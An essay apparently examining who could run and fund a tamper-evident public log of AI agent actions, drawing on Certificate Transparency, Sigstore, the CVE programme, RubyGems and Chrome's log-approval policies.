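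Rival states would be unlikely to accept a single national log, even though it would be the simplest arrangement, with one place to search and one set of rules for companies to follow. The web provides a precedent. After sanctions in 2022 made it difficult for Russian websites to renew certificates from Western authorities, Russia set up its own certificate authority. Russia's Yandex browser accepts that authority's certificates, but Chrome and Firefox do not. If agents needed receipts from a US log, China would have a similar reason to build its own.

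A rival state could still use some of the evidence in a foreign log. Checking an inclusion proof gives the same result in any country, so if witnesses outside the United States had signed the checkpoint, a Chinese court could be confident that a US log contained a particular entry by a particular time. The court could not be confident that the log contained everything it should, so the log would be much weaker evidence that nothing else had happened.

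Under mutual recognition, each country would run its own log and accept receipts from the others. Electronic passports work similarly. Each country signs its own, and border officers elsewhere check the signature, even when the two governments are on bad terms. But an agent log, unlike a passport, has to be complete as well as authentic, and a foreign government would have to take its completeness on trust.

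Such agreements can also collapse. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of US surveillance. Companies might choose the recognised log with the weakest rules, so the agreement would need minimum standards and a way to suspend a log that broke them.

Countries could instead each keep their own log and witness one another's. Japan's witness would check and sign the US log's checkpoints, and the US witness would do the same for Japan's. No country would have to send its citizens' records abroad, because a witness needs only checkpoints and proofs. This would probably be the easiest arrangement for rivals to accept, since neither would have to trust the other's government.

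Preventing a split view would require witnesses from many countries, because allies could act together. If a bloc of *f* countries is willing to sign false histories, a log with *n* national witnesses and a quorum of *q* needs 2*q* − *n* > *f* to prevent a split view. The same bloc could also refuse to sign, so the other countries must be able to reach the quorum without it, which means *n* − *f* ≥ *q*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* > 3*f*. Guarding against a bloc of four countries would therefore require at least 13 witnesses, with a quorum of nine. If each bloc had a single witness instead, four blocs and a quorum of three would be enough, as long as only one bloc misbehaved.

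Even with mutual witnessing, a government could keep an entry out of its own log. To make that harder, the countries could require the shopping agent's provider to send the same commitment to the US, Irish and Japanese logs before the agent placed the order. If the US log refused the entry, the other two would have it, and anyone comparing the three could see that it was missing. The provider would also find it harder to give each government a different version of the instruction. Each country would learn when the entry arrived and which company sent it, but not what the shopper asked for.

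## Can a standards consortium or a nonprofit stay independent of those who pay for it?

A consortium or a nonprofit could keep an agent log out of the hands of any single company or government. But someone has to pay for the log, most likely the companies whose agents it records. Individual users have little reason to fund it, since a shopper whose agent bought a shirt she didn't want won't subscribe to a log that she may need once in her life.

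### Writing a standard is not the same as running a log

The IETF has no paying members. Anyone can join its discussions, and its working groups decide by rough consensus. It publishes specifications for logs but doesn't operate any. The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), which publishes the protocols that witnesses and the newer certificate logs use, doesn't operate logs either. Since neither body decides which entries a log accepts, a company has little to gain by pressing either of them to have an entry removed.

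The people who write a standard may also run logs under it. Valsorda designed the newer kind of certificate log, and his company, Geomys, runs one called Tuscolo. In *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, Valsorda (2025) announced that Tuscolo would limit the total rate of requests from readers whose software did not supply an email address. In the discussion, Ayer objected that the rules of Certificate Transparency (CT) forbid operators from imposing conditions on reading a log. Valsorda dropped another limit that Ayer had criticised, but he kept this one and suggested adding it to the C2SP specification.

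Another participant, Pierre Barre, argued that a dishonest operator could use the address to pick out one monitor and show it a different log. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who hosts Tuscolo, answered that the address was only for reaching people whose software had gone wrong, and that such an operator could recognise readers by their network addresses anyway. Barre later objected that browsers shouldn't depend on a "personal spec repository" that doesn't decide by consensus. The stakes were low, and Valsorda had already said he was content to let the browsers decide. But an agent platform in the same position could write a rule that suited its own log, and the stakes would be higher if the rule concerned which entries the log could refuse.

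Some projects also need more than a specification and code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, cites Sigstore as a prime example of a project that is more useful because a community runs a shared copy for everyone. A shared copy needs a legal owner to sign contracts, hold the signing key and answer court orders. We can infer very little from the IETF's openness about who that owner would be.

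### Two groups of voters at the CA/Browser Forum

A consortium can give the companies under scrutiny a vote without giving them control. The CA/Browser Forum writes the rules for issuing web certificates. Its voting members are certificate issuers, which are the certificate authorities (CAs), and certificate consumers, which are mostly browser makers. Its *Bylaws* require a proposal to win at least two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and at least half plus one of those cast by consumers, not counting abstentions. Each organisation has one vote, and a company that qualifies as both issuer and consumer must choose which to vote as.

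Issuers outnumbered consumers 21 to 4 in the vote on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot Forum-12* (2020), and all voted in favour. At that turnout, the proposal needed 14 issuers and three consumers to pass, so eight issuers or two consumers could have blocked it. If the forum had counted all the votes together, the issuers could have passed any proposal without the consumers' support.

The same arrangement can block stricter rules. In 2019, browser makers backed a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about a year. It failed, with only about a third of the voting issuers in favour, and in 2020 Apple imposed the limit through its own browser. Issuers later accepted a much shorter limit of 47 days. *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, by AppViewX, which sells certificate-management software, reports that 25 issuers and four browser makers voted in favour, five members abstained and nobody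 voted against. The issuers may have been persuaded, but they also knew from 2020 that a browser maker could act without them.

For an agent log, developers and platforms could form one group, and banks, retailers and consumer organisations the other. The second group, representing shoppers, could then veto weaker rules, though developers and platforms could also veto stronger ones. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote in the forum, a gap that an agent consortium would need to fill. Auditors' bodies can attend as associate members and individuals can join as interested parties, but neither can vote or propose a ballot. Browser makers have represented users' interests fairly well, partly because a fake certificate harms their product. There is no obvious equivalent for agents, since many of the companies that might speak for shoppers also sell agents.

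### What a seat costs at the Agentic AI Foundation

The industry already has a consortium for agent standards, and its voting rules are much less balanced. The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after shared tools such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside data and software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists eight founding Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least six develop agents or tools for building agents.

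The prices and rights appear in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page:

| Membership | Price for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, none available) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can stand for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | No seat and no vote |

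The board influences the budget and approves new technical projects. So if someone proposed a public log of agent actions, the companies it would record would decide whether to adopt it. A consumer group could attend but not vote. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the technical committee also has one representative from each Platinum member.

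According to Nalley, the foundation's technical committee records its meetings and anyone can watch them, and all members can join the working groups, which include one on "observability and traceability" and another on "identity and trust". The Platinum members also compete fiercely with one another, so OpenAI would presumably object to a log that favoured Google.

That rivalry protects the companies from one another, but it doesn't protect shoppers from rules that suit all of them. Every agent provider would benefit from being allowed to log purchases without the instructions behind them, or from having more time to report incidents. Stigler described this imbalance between a few firms and a scattered public. The foundation could be a good place to agree on a format for receipts, but it would need different voting rules before it could credibly run the log.

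### A nonprofit with regulators above it

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) is another model for governing a shared record. International financial authorities set it up in 2014, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to tell which company owed what to whom. It coordinates a system that gives companies and other legal entities unique 20-character codes.

GLEIF leaves issuing the codes to dozens of competing organizations that it accredits, including stock exchanges, data companies and business registries. A company chooses an issuer, pays it a fee and supplies its details, which the issuer checks against official records. GLEIF monitors the quality of the data and publishes the combined database for free. A company that dislikes its issuer can move to another and keep its code.

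GLEIF depends financially on the issuers it accredits and supervises, which pay it for the codes they manage. However, a committee of public authorities from more than 50 countries oversees GLEIF, and the issuers don't control that committee. The issuers also can't easily cut off the system's funding, because the law creates demand for the codes. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have in effect stopped investment firms from trading for a corporate client that doesn't have a code.

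An agent log could copy this arrangement, with consumer-protection, privacy and financial authorities on the committee and a fee for each entry. Because the authorities would come from many countries, any one government would find it harder to manipulate the log than if it ran the log alone.

But GLEIF's record is weak evidence about whether companies would log damaging facts. A company wants its code because it can't trade without one, and having a code is rarely embarrassing. The system's data is less complete when the information is more sensitive. For example, companies are also asked to name their parent companies, but they can decline by giving one of several accepted reasons. Many codes also lapse because their owners stop paying to renew them, after which nobody regularly checks the details.

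### Let's Encrypt logs its own certificates

Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit CA that Chan suggested as a model for certifying agent identifiers, also operates certificate logs, currently Sycamore and Willow. On its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page, it invites all publicly trusted CAs to submit certificates and asks organisations to sponsor the work or donate.

Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit, but it still has a conflict of interest in running certificate logs. It issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates, so its logs largely record its own conduct. If it issued a certificate by mistake, it would have a reason to keep that certificate out of its logs. Let's Encrypt reported in 2025 that certificate authorities ran most of the dozen or more log services then operating, so this conflict is common.

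The web can tolerate this because Chrome requires receipts from at least two different operators, so receipts from Sycamore and Willow, which share an operator, wouldn't be enough. An agent log run by a single nonprofit would not have that protection. If the nonprofit also issued identities to agents, as Chan's model would suggest, it would be in the same position as a platform under Hood's AGTP-LOG.

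In 2019, Sectigo, a commercial CA with its own certificates to log, paid a large part of the first year's costs of Oak, Let's Encrypt's main log at the time. Sectigo (2019) explained that few logs could handle large volumes, and that if one or two failed, CAs might be unable to log certificates as Chrome required. Keeping its own business running was a good reason for Sectigo to fund a log used to check its conduct, because it would have gained nothing from a log that browsers stopped trusting. Agent developers don't have this reason yet, since their agents can make purchases without a receipt from a log.

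### Who staffs Sigstore's log

Sigstore's public log depends on donated labour as well as money. *Running Sigstore as a Managed Service* (Anderson, 2023) describes how OpenSSF runs the service with engineers volunteered by several member companies. They take turns being on call, hold monthly practice exercises and aim to keep the service available 99.5% of the time. The service runs on Google's cloud. The team keeps its detailed settings in a private repository for security reasons, so outsiders can't examine them.

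The Linux Foundation's *Sigstore Announces General Availability at SigstoreCon* names Google, Red Hat, GitHub and Chainguard among Sigstore's sponsors. Chainguard, a software security company, also promised money and staff in *A call to standardize on digital signatures for software security with Sigstore*. Because Sigstore has several sponsors, it could probably survive losing any one of them, but if Google left, it would have to replace a sponsor, some of its expertise and its cloud host at the same time.

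Companies also dominate the bodies above Sigstore. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 people on the governing board, of whom 18 work for companies and the other two come from New York University and the Rust Foundation. OpenSSF also lists a company as the employer of all nine members of the 2026 technical council, which oversees Sigstore. The community elected six of them and the board appointed three, so elections alone haven't brought in people from outside the industry.

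None of this seems to have led to misconduct, because a typical entry shows that someone signed a piece of software, and the log's sponsors want people to find it. The log would be under more strain if its entries could expose Google or GitHub to a lawsuit. Engineers on loan from a company would then be in an awkward position because its lawyers could ask them to delay an entry, even if they never did.

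Demand is also growing quickly. According to OpenSSF's annual report, the number of different identities using the log each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a redesigned log that costs less to run and can handle more requests. OpenSSF also paid Trail of Bits to update the log's monitoring software.

### What certificate logs cost

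Sigstore's redesigned log follows the newer design for certificate logs, which has greatly changed costs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's older logs were "approaching seven figures", or close to $1 million. Aas attributes this mainly to their use of relational databases, which need powerful machines with fast disks and a lot of memory. Each six-month section of a log, called a shard, took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload the database.

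The newer design stores the log as ordinary files, each holding up to 256 hashes or certificates. A full file never changes, so a cheap web server or a content delivery network can hand out copies without calculating anything. Monitors fetch the files and work out the proofs. The operator also adds each certificate to the log before returning a receipt, which removes the merge delay behind many of the failures Ayer counted. McPherrin (2025) reported in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that, as of December 2025, the replacements were usable and many CAs were already getting receipts from them.

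Geomys reports that the Tuscolo log costs £7,760 ($10,350) a year. The hardware cost £5,250, and hosting and support cost £500 a month, so the total appears to spread the hardware cost over about three years. In *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*, Valsorda (2026) says the log was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and about 260 gigabytes of storage. He pays for it himself, partly to prove how cheap a log can be, and the annual cost doesn't appear to include a salary for his time.

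The design accounts for only part of the gap between the two figures, because Let's Encrypt's figure covers several shards on a commercial cloud, while Geomys has one machine in a data centre. Let's Encrypt expects its new logs to cost more than Tuscolo but far less than its old ones.

*Static Certificate Transparency*, by MerkleMap, a company that runs a certificate search service, disputes the higher figure. It calculates that 20 terabytes of Amazon database storage costs only $27,600 a year, and argues that the databases shouldn't cost more than $200,000 even with large machines and several copies. It also objects that Let's Encrypt didn't mention in the announcement that Amazon Web Services is one of its largest sponsors, at a level that requires at least $500,000. MerkleMap thinks the new design sends more traffic to Amazon's storage services.

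MerkleMap is right that Let's Encrypt could have mentioned the sponsorship, and outsiders can't check the total without an itemised bill. But Aas blamed the use of databases, including their machines and memory, and not just the price of disk space. The suspicion about Amazon is also weak, because the new design can run without it, as Tuscolo shows, and Let's Encrypt expected to spend less. MerkleMap has an interest too, since it would have to adapt its software to the new logs. The argument would have been shorter if Let's Encrypt had published its costs in as much detail as Geomys did, and an agent log that depends on sponsorship should probably be required to publish that much.

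### Why an agent log could cost more

Valsorda says in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that one person working business hours can probably run a certificate log. The log needs to be available only 99% of the time over three months, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime, because certificate authorities can switch to another log. If agents had to wait for a receipt from a single log before acting, an outage on a Saturday night would stop them all, so the log would need engineers on call around the clock.

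Volume would be higher too. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* reports that AI is increasing the load on public software registries, and that the main one for Python was adding nearly 900 packages a day in 2026. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) says open-source projects rely on donated computing as well. Donations might not keep up with a log whose traffic grows as fast as the use of agents.

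A rough estimate of where the money might go starts with a billion entries a day, or about 11,600 a second. Tuscolo is configured to accept up to 750 certificates a second in each shard, so 16 shards would handle the average load. Doubling that to allow for busy periods and breakdowns, with one machine per shard, gives 32 machines. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
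|---|---|---|
| Machines and hosting | 32 at Tuscolo's $10,350 each | $0.3 million |
| Engineers | Six at $200,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Disputes | One enquiry for every million entries, at $10 each | $3.7 million |
| Legal demands | 500 a year, at $2,000 each | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$6.2 million** |

The total is about $17 per million entries, or less than two-thousandths of a cent per action. Hardware accounts for only about 5% of it. The estimate depends heavily on disputes. If one entry in 100,000 led to an enquiry, those enquiries alone would cost $36.5 million. Giving the shopper a receipt with its proof would save money and protect her privacy, because her bank could check the receipt without contacting the operator.

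The estimate also leaves out the cost of persuading people to take part, which could be substantial. *Sigstore code signing service becomes generally available* reports that OpenSSF once put the cost of getting more open-source projects to sign their software at $13 million for the first year.

A fee for each entry could cover $6.2 million quite easily, but a provider that submitted half the entries would then supply half the budget. A reserve helps the operator refuse such a provider's demands. If a funder that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, a reserve worth *R* years of spending lasts

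*R* / *s* years.

A log with one year's spending in the bank could run for two years after losing a funder that paid half its costs, or ten years after losing one that paid a tenth. This assumes the other funders stay and costs don't fall.

### When one government paid for the CVE list

The CVE list of software flaws nearly lost its main source of funding in April 2025. The list gives each publicly known flaw a number so that security teams can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE warned that the funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The expiring contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension was for 11 months, according to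 The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

CISA said the programme was a priority and that it acted to prevent any gap in service. MITRE said CISA had found additional funding to keep the programme going. But some members of the CVE board announced a separate nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* reports their concern that the whole world relied on a process with a single funder. Kent Landfield, an officer of the foundation, said the programme was "too important to be vulnerable itself", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025).

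The second deadline, in March 2026, passed quietly. CISA had told the board in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online report reposted on longform.social. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* says that even the board couldn't see what was in the new contract. One commentator, in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, claims, as his own view, that the CVE Foundation had more than enough money lined up and that CISA campaigned to keep control. CISA says the programme is fully funded.

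Congress is now considering a firmer basis for the programme. A plan reported in June would write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). CISA has also drawn up a new framework for the programme (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). A law would make a sudden lapse less likely, but it would also tie the list more closely to one government.

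Nothing in this dispute suggests that CISA told MITRE to remove or change an entry. The danger was that the list would stop. For an agent log, a stoppage would be nearly as bad as tampering, since a missing month of records can't be recreated later. MITRE's nonprofit status did little to reduce that danger. The board could speak up for users, but it didn't hold the contract or control the money.

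### The dispute over RubyGems

In the RubyGems dispute, the two sides disagree about whether a funder took control or a nonprofit did its job. Ruby Central, an American nonprofit, runs RubyGems.org, where programmers download packages for the Ruby language. For years, a group of maintainers, some paid by Ruby Central, had looked after the software used to install those packages. In September 2025, Ruby Central took control of the group's GitHub accounts and removed long-standing maintainers.

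Ruby Central said it was protecting the supply of software from attack. Criminals had recently taken over the accounts of people who maintain popular packages, and Ruby Central wanted formal agreements with anyone with powerful access. The removed maintainers replied that the code belonged to the project, not to Ruby Central, and one of them called the move a hostile takeover.

Joel Drapper, a Ruby developer, reported that financial pressure led to the change. By his account, another sponsor had withdrawn $250,000 a year over an unrelated disagreement about a conference speaker. This left Ruby Central dependent on Shopify, the e-commerce company, which then demanded the change. A board member, writing for himself, also described a choice between tighter controls and losing the funding that kept the service online. But he presented the demand as a reasonable one about security, and Ruby Central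 denied that a company had taken over.

Both accounts could be largely true. A funder can make a sensible request that also moves power towards an organisation it supports, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. The sponsor of an agent log might likewise ask the operator to remove a troublesome engineer's access to the signing key, and would almost certainly cite security. The operator would be in a stronger position if its rules already stated who may hold the key, who can remove them and how much notice they get. Ruby Central and the maintainers had to argue about these questions after access had been removed.

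The handover also went badly. Ruby Central later reported that it had removed people's individual access but had not changed the password for its main cloud account, and it didn't regain control of that account until 30 September. It said it found no evidence of harm to users' data or packages.

In October 2025, the team that develops the Ruby language took over the installation software, while Ruby Central continued to run RubyGems.org. Some of the former maintainers were able to set up a competing server because the packages are public and programmers can choose where to download them from. Engineers who left an agent log could also copy its entries, but they couldn't take its signing key, so a new log would be of little use until banks and retailers agreed to accept it.

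### Bluesky's plan to give up its identity directory

The social network Bluesky has proposed giving up control of its account directory, PLC, before a crisis forces it to. The directory records each account's keys and hosting service so that people can move to another company without losing their identity. In September 2025, Bluesky announced that it would help set up an independent association in Switzerland to run the directory. It is unclear how far the handover has progressed since then, so the plan is better evidence of Bluesky's intentions than of how well such an association works.

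The directory resembles an agent log in some ways. Each change to an account carries a signature, and anyone can download the history and check it. The operator can't invent a change without one of the account's keys, but it can refuse a change, delay it or hide it. If someone steals a less important key and uses it to take over an account, the owner has 72 hours to reverse the change with a more important key, and the operator decides when those 72 hours began.

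Bluesky's reason for moving the directory to an association is that other companies won't want to build on a network whose identities depend on a competitor. Supporters can fairly say that the move would remove Bluesky's power to shut out a rival. A sceptic could answer that the new association will need Bluesky's engineers and probably its money for some time, and that a founder usually has considerable influence over who joins the first board.

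Moving the directory would also leave most of the keys with Bluesky. Its hosting service normally holds the keys that can change users' accounts, so the company could still sign changes on their behalf, and the association would record them as valid. An agent platform could likewise hand its log to a Swiss association and still sign every entry.

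## Who decides which logs count?

An association can run a log well and still receive no entries. Certificate authorities (CAs) send certificates to public logs because browsers refuse certificates that lack receipts from accepted logs. According to Chromium's guide to Certificate Transparency, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, issuing an unlogged certificate isn't misconduct, but the certificate won't work in Chrome. The website's owner would soon complain, so Google doesn't need inspectors to make CAs use the logs.

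(Google may have gone further this year. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a guide from a certificate reseller, tells DigiCert's customers to expect forced logging from 1 June 2026.)

Whoever chooses the accepted logs therefore has power over every operator, including independent ones.

### How a log gets onto Chrome's list

Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets out the process for a new operator:

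1. The operator files a request on Chromium's issue tracker. By doing so, it declares that it is organisationally independent of all existing operators, and it must tell Google if that changes.
2. It describes its logs, including any certificates it plans to refuse. Google expects a log to accept certificates from every CA that Chrome trusts.
3. Google tests the logs. It checks that they stay available, only ever grow, and look the same "from every point of view". Operators also have to accept test certificates from Google, so that it can time how long an entry takes to appear.
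4. If Google finds no serious problems, it adds the logs to Chrome's list and keeps testing them.

The declaration rules out one company posing as two operators, but two separate companies could still share an investor or depend on the same large customer.

Google gives each log one of six states.

| State | What it means | Do its receipts count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Google is still testing the log | No |
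| Qualified | The log has passed and is on the current list | Yes, but older copies of Chrome may not recognise it yet |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that checks receipts recognises the log | Yes |
| Read-only | The log takes no new certificates but still serves old ones | Yes |
| Retired | Chrome has stopped relying on the log for new receipts, usually because the operator broke the rules | Only if the receipt predates retirement, is embedded in the certificate, and accompanies one from a log that Chrome still accepts |
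| Rejected | The log failed its tests, or all its certificates have expired | No |

A new log takes about ten weeks to go from qualified to usable. Chrome stops checking receipts if its copy of the list is more than 70 days old, so by then no browser still enforces a list that lacks the new log. But this means someone could turn off the check by blocking a browser's updates for 70 days.

Google includes logs at its "sole discretion" and can remove one "at any time, and for any reason". Some discretion is sensible because Google needs to act quickly if someone hacks a log. In practice, Chrome's engineers discuss incidents on a public mailing list, publish each log's availability daily, and aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). But the process has become slightly harder to follow. *Discontinuing Qualified/Rejected log announcements* (DeBlasio, 2025) stated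 that Chrome would no longer announce when a log qualified or was rejected, so outsiders have to watch the list or the individual requests.

### From one Google log to two operators

For years, at least one of a certificate's receipts had to come from a log that Google ran. Ristić explains that there were few operators at first, and several of them could have colluded to hide a certificate. The requirement ensured that Google saw every certificate, but everyone else had to trust Google. Its logs were also a single point of failure for the whole web. Google's log team acknowledged concerns that it was running too many logs and, in a post on Chromium's issue tracker, proposed closing some of them to new entries during 2019.

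Apple instead required receipts from more than one operator, without insisting on any particular one. Clint Wilson (2021), in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, wrote of "an inherent risk" in letting all of a certificate's receipts come from one operator. Apple planned to enforce its rule from 21 April 2021. After Chrome began auditing receipts itself, it dropped its requirement for a Google receipt and adopted a rule similar to Apple's for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

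Under Chrome's current rule, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and one that lasts longer needs three. At least two different operators must have issued them, and Chrome must still accept at least one of the logs. (The rule is slightly different for the few websites that send receipts separately from the certificate.)

The new rule has changed practice less than expected. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that most large CAs still got their receipts from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only one spreading its certificates evenly over the usable logs. An AI system built the dashboard, and Valsorda had not read its code, but two of the CAs broadly confirmed the findings. Sectigo said it had always used a fixed list of logs. Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, said its submission software needed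 updating because the old Google rule no longer applied.

Valsorda's figures also show a weakness in Chrome's rule, which counts a log operator even if it issued the certificate. Sectigo's certificates carried one receipt from a Google log and one from Sectigo's own, and DigiCert likewise used Google's logs and its own. A CA that wanted to hide a certificate would therefore need help from only one other operator. The same rule for agent logs would let a shopping agent's provider supply one of the two receipts for its own agent's purchases.

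### Eight operators, five of them issuers

Acer's talk in October 2025 listed eight operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. There were six in 2024, before Geomys and IPng Networks joined. Five of the eight (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia) are also CAs, so they help to keep a record of their own conduct.

Google issues certificates, runs logs that record them, and decides which logs count. In March 2026, someone at Google Trust Services wrote that it and the Chrome team were "organizationally far apart within Google". That may be true, but Google can reorganize without asking anyone, so the separation is weaker than one between two companies. Google has shown some restraint, however, by giving up the rule that guaranteed its logs a place in every certificate.

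Even with eight operators, few may be usable at a given time, because each gatekeeper approves logs on its own timetable. In *Call for 2027 Log Shards*, Stradling (2025) pointed out that in early November 2025 Sectigo was the only operator with usable 2027 logs on Apple's list. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, so from the end of that month some new ones would expire in 2027 and need receipts from a second operator. Three older logs from two other operators, TrustAsia and Let's Encrypt, covered part of January 2027, which gave Apple a little more time. Other operators had logs ready, but Apple had not yet made them usable.

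### Apple's list, and Mozilla's use of Google's

Apple runs a separate programme with similar rules. It requires a log to be available 99% of the time by Apple's own measurements, never to show conflicting histories, and to accept every CA in Apple's trust store. A log must be qualified for at least 74 days before it becomes usable. Apple can reject or retire any log at its discretion.

Small technical differences between the lists can matter a lot to operators. In the discussion of Valsorda's dashboard, Stradling wrote that Apple still required at least one receipt from a log of the older design. A CA therefore couldn't rely only on newer logs such as Tuscolo, Sycamore and Willow, even though they are much cheaper to run. The rule sends work to operators that still run older logs, though Apple probably didn't intend to favour any company.

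Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, relies on Google to admit logs instead of running a full programme of its own. Ben Wilson (2025) explained in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* that Mozilla recognises the logs on Chrome's list and asks operators to apply through Google. Mozilla can still disqualify a log to protect its users.

Mozilla also needed Google's permission. Google lets CAs and monitors use its list freely, but other software needs written consent before using it to decide which certificates to accept. DeBlasio, who manages the Chrome team responsible, confirmed in February 2026 that Mozilla had asked for and received consent.

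Google has a reasonable explanation for this restriction. Some Android apps that had copied Chrome's checks broke, crashing as soon as people opened them. DeBlasio told a conference in October 2025 that this affected tens of millions of users, including customers of McDonald's, UPS and several banks. If Google had to avoid breaking such apps, it could no longer remove a bad log quickly.

DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, announced the solution, which is to give unauthorised apps a frozen list. Google's servers have tried to recognise these apps since April. Google adds no new real logs to the frozen list, but it includes two "mimics", which are just pairs of signing keys whose private halves Google has published. CAs can use the keys to make receipts that keep the old apps working. Anyone else can make these receipts too, so an app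 that accepts them no longer checks whether a certificate is in any log.

Google did this openly, and it wants developers to stop using the list. But the episode also shows how much control a gatekeeper has. The app's check proves nothing, even though the app still performs it, every signature is valid, and the real logs are unchanged.

Google also planned a series of temporary breakages from July to warn developers. A company posting in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* said a full breakage would cut off millions of older clients from its services. DigiCert told customers in *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* (2026) that it "does not control how CT logs are used or enforced", although it operates several of the logs.

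### Why an honest mistake can end a log

Google can't tell whether an operator broke the rules by accident or on purpose, so it treats serious or sustained failures as if they were intentional. The 2020 retirement of the log DigiCert Log Server 2 is an example.

On 2 May 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in the software that managed DigiCert's servers and may have obtained the signing key for its Log Server 2. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) announced a few days later that Chrome would retire the log on 19 May. Nobody accused DigiCert of misconduct, but anyone with the key could sign receipts for certificates that were never logged, so Chrome could no longer rely on that log's receipts alone.

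O'Brien retired the log instead of rejecting it because rejection would have made millions of certificates fail. Each certificate had at least one other receipt from a log that Chrome still accepted, so it kept working and remained publicly logged.

Chrome still gave some weight to receipts dated up to the start of 4 May, when the log stopped accepting certificates. Corey Bonnell, a participant in the discussion, asked why the cut-off fell about 24 hours after the break-in. O'Brien replied that the protection came from the second receipt, so an earlier date would have protected no one and would only have broken certificates that CAs had issued properly in the meantime.

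Google is less rigid than its "as if intentional" principle suggests. It has kept several logs that added entries late, as Ayer's list of failures shows. DeBlasio's October 2025 *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* said the policy now gave some insight into how his team judges an incident's severity. Google says it considers the operator's response.

A gatekeeper can be this strict only if other logs are available. If agents needed receipts from one particular log and someone stole that log's key, the gatekeeper would have to stop every agent or keep accepting a log it no longer trusted. It would probably keep accepting the log, and the log's operator would know that.

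Logs of agent activity would also need different retirement rules. Google encourages operators to shut down retired certificate logs and destroy their keys, which does little harm because certificates soon expire. But the shopper's dispute over her shirt could last longer than the log that recorded her instruction. A gatekeeper for agent logs should make sure other organisations hold full copies of a log before retiring it.

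### A design in which issuers keep their own logs

Chrome plans to change who runs the web's logs, partly to prepare for future quantum computers, which could break the signatures that certificates use today. The replacement signatures are much larger. In an October 2025 talk on the subject, DeBlasio gave 64 bytes for a common signature today and 2,420 bytes for its likely successor. A certificate with two receipts contains at least three signatures, and those three would grow from 192 bytes to 7,260.

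Merkle Tree Certificates save space by making the log part of issuing a certificate. At present, a CA gets receipts from logs that other organisations may run. In the new design:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the website, then adds an entry to a log that the CA itself keeps.
2. It signs a checkpoint that covers the entry.
3. A mirror run by another organisation copies the new entries and signs as well.
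4. The website receives a certificate made up of the entry, an inclusion proof and the two signatures.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that this makes it impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

DeBlasio's 2025 talk covered several options Chrome had for the outside signatures, including requiring two outside mirrors, which would have been closest to the present rule, and relying on Chrome's own signature with no outside mirrors. In April 2026, his *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* previewed an option between these two, which requires the CA's signature and one from a mirror run by someone else. He said finding enough log capacity had been hard for years because there are "few incentives" to run a log. Chrome therefore expects CAs, at least initially, to run mirrors that all other CAs can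 use.

None of this was final in April, but a follow-up in late May kept the two-signature rule. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) asked all test participants to run a mirror and said Chrome would look for at least 99% availability over 30 days. Let's Encrypt has since committed to the design and hopes to have a production system in 2027.

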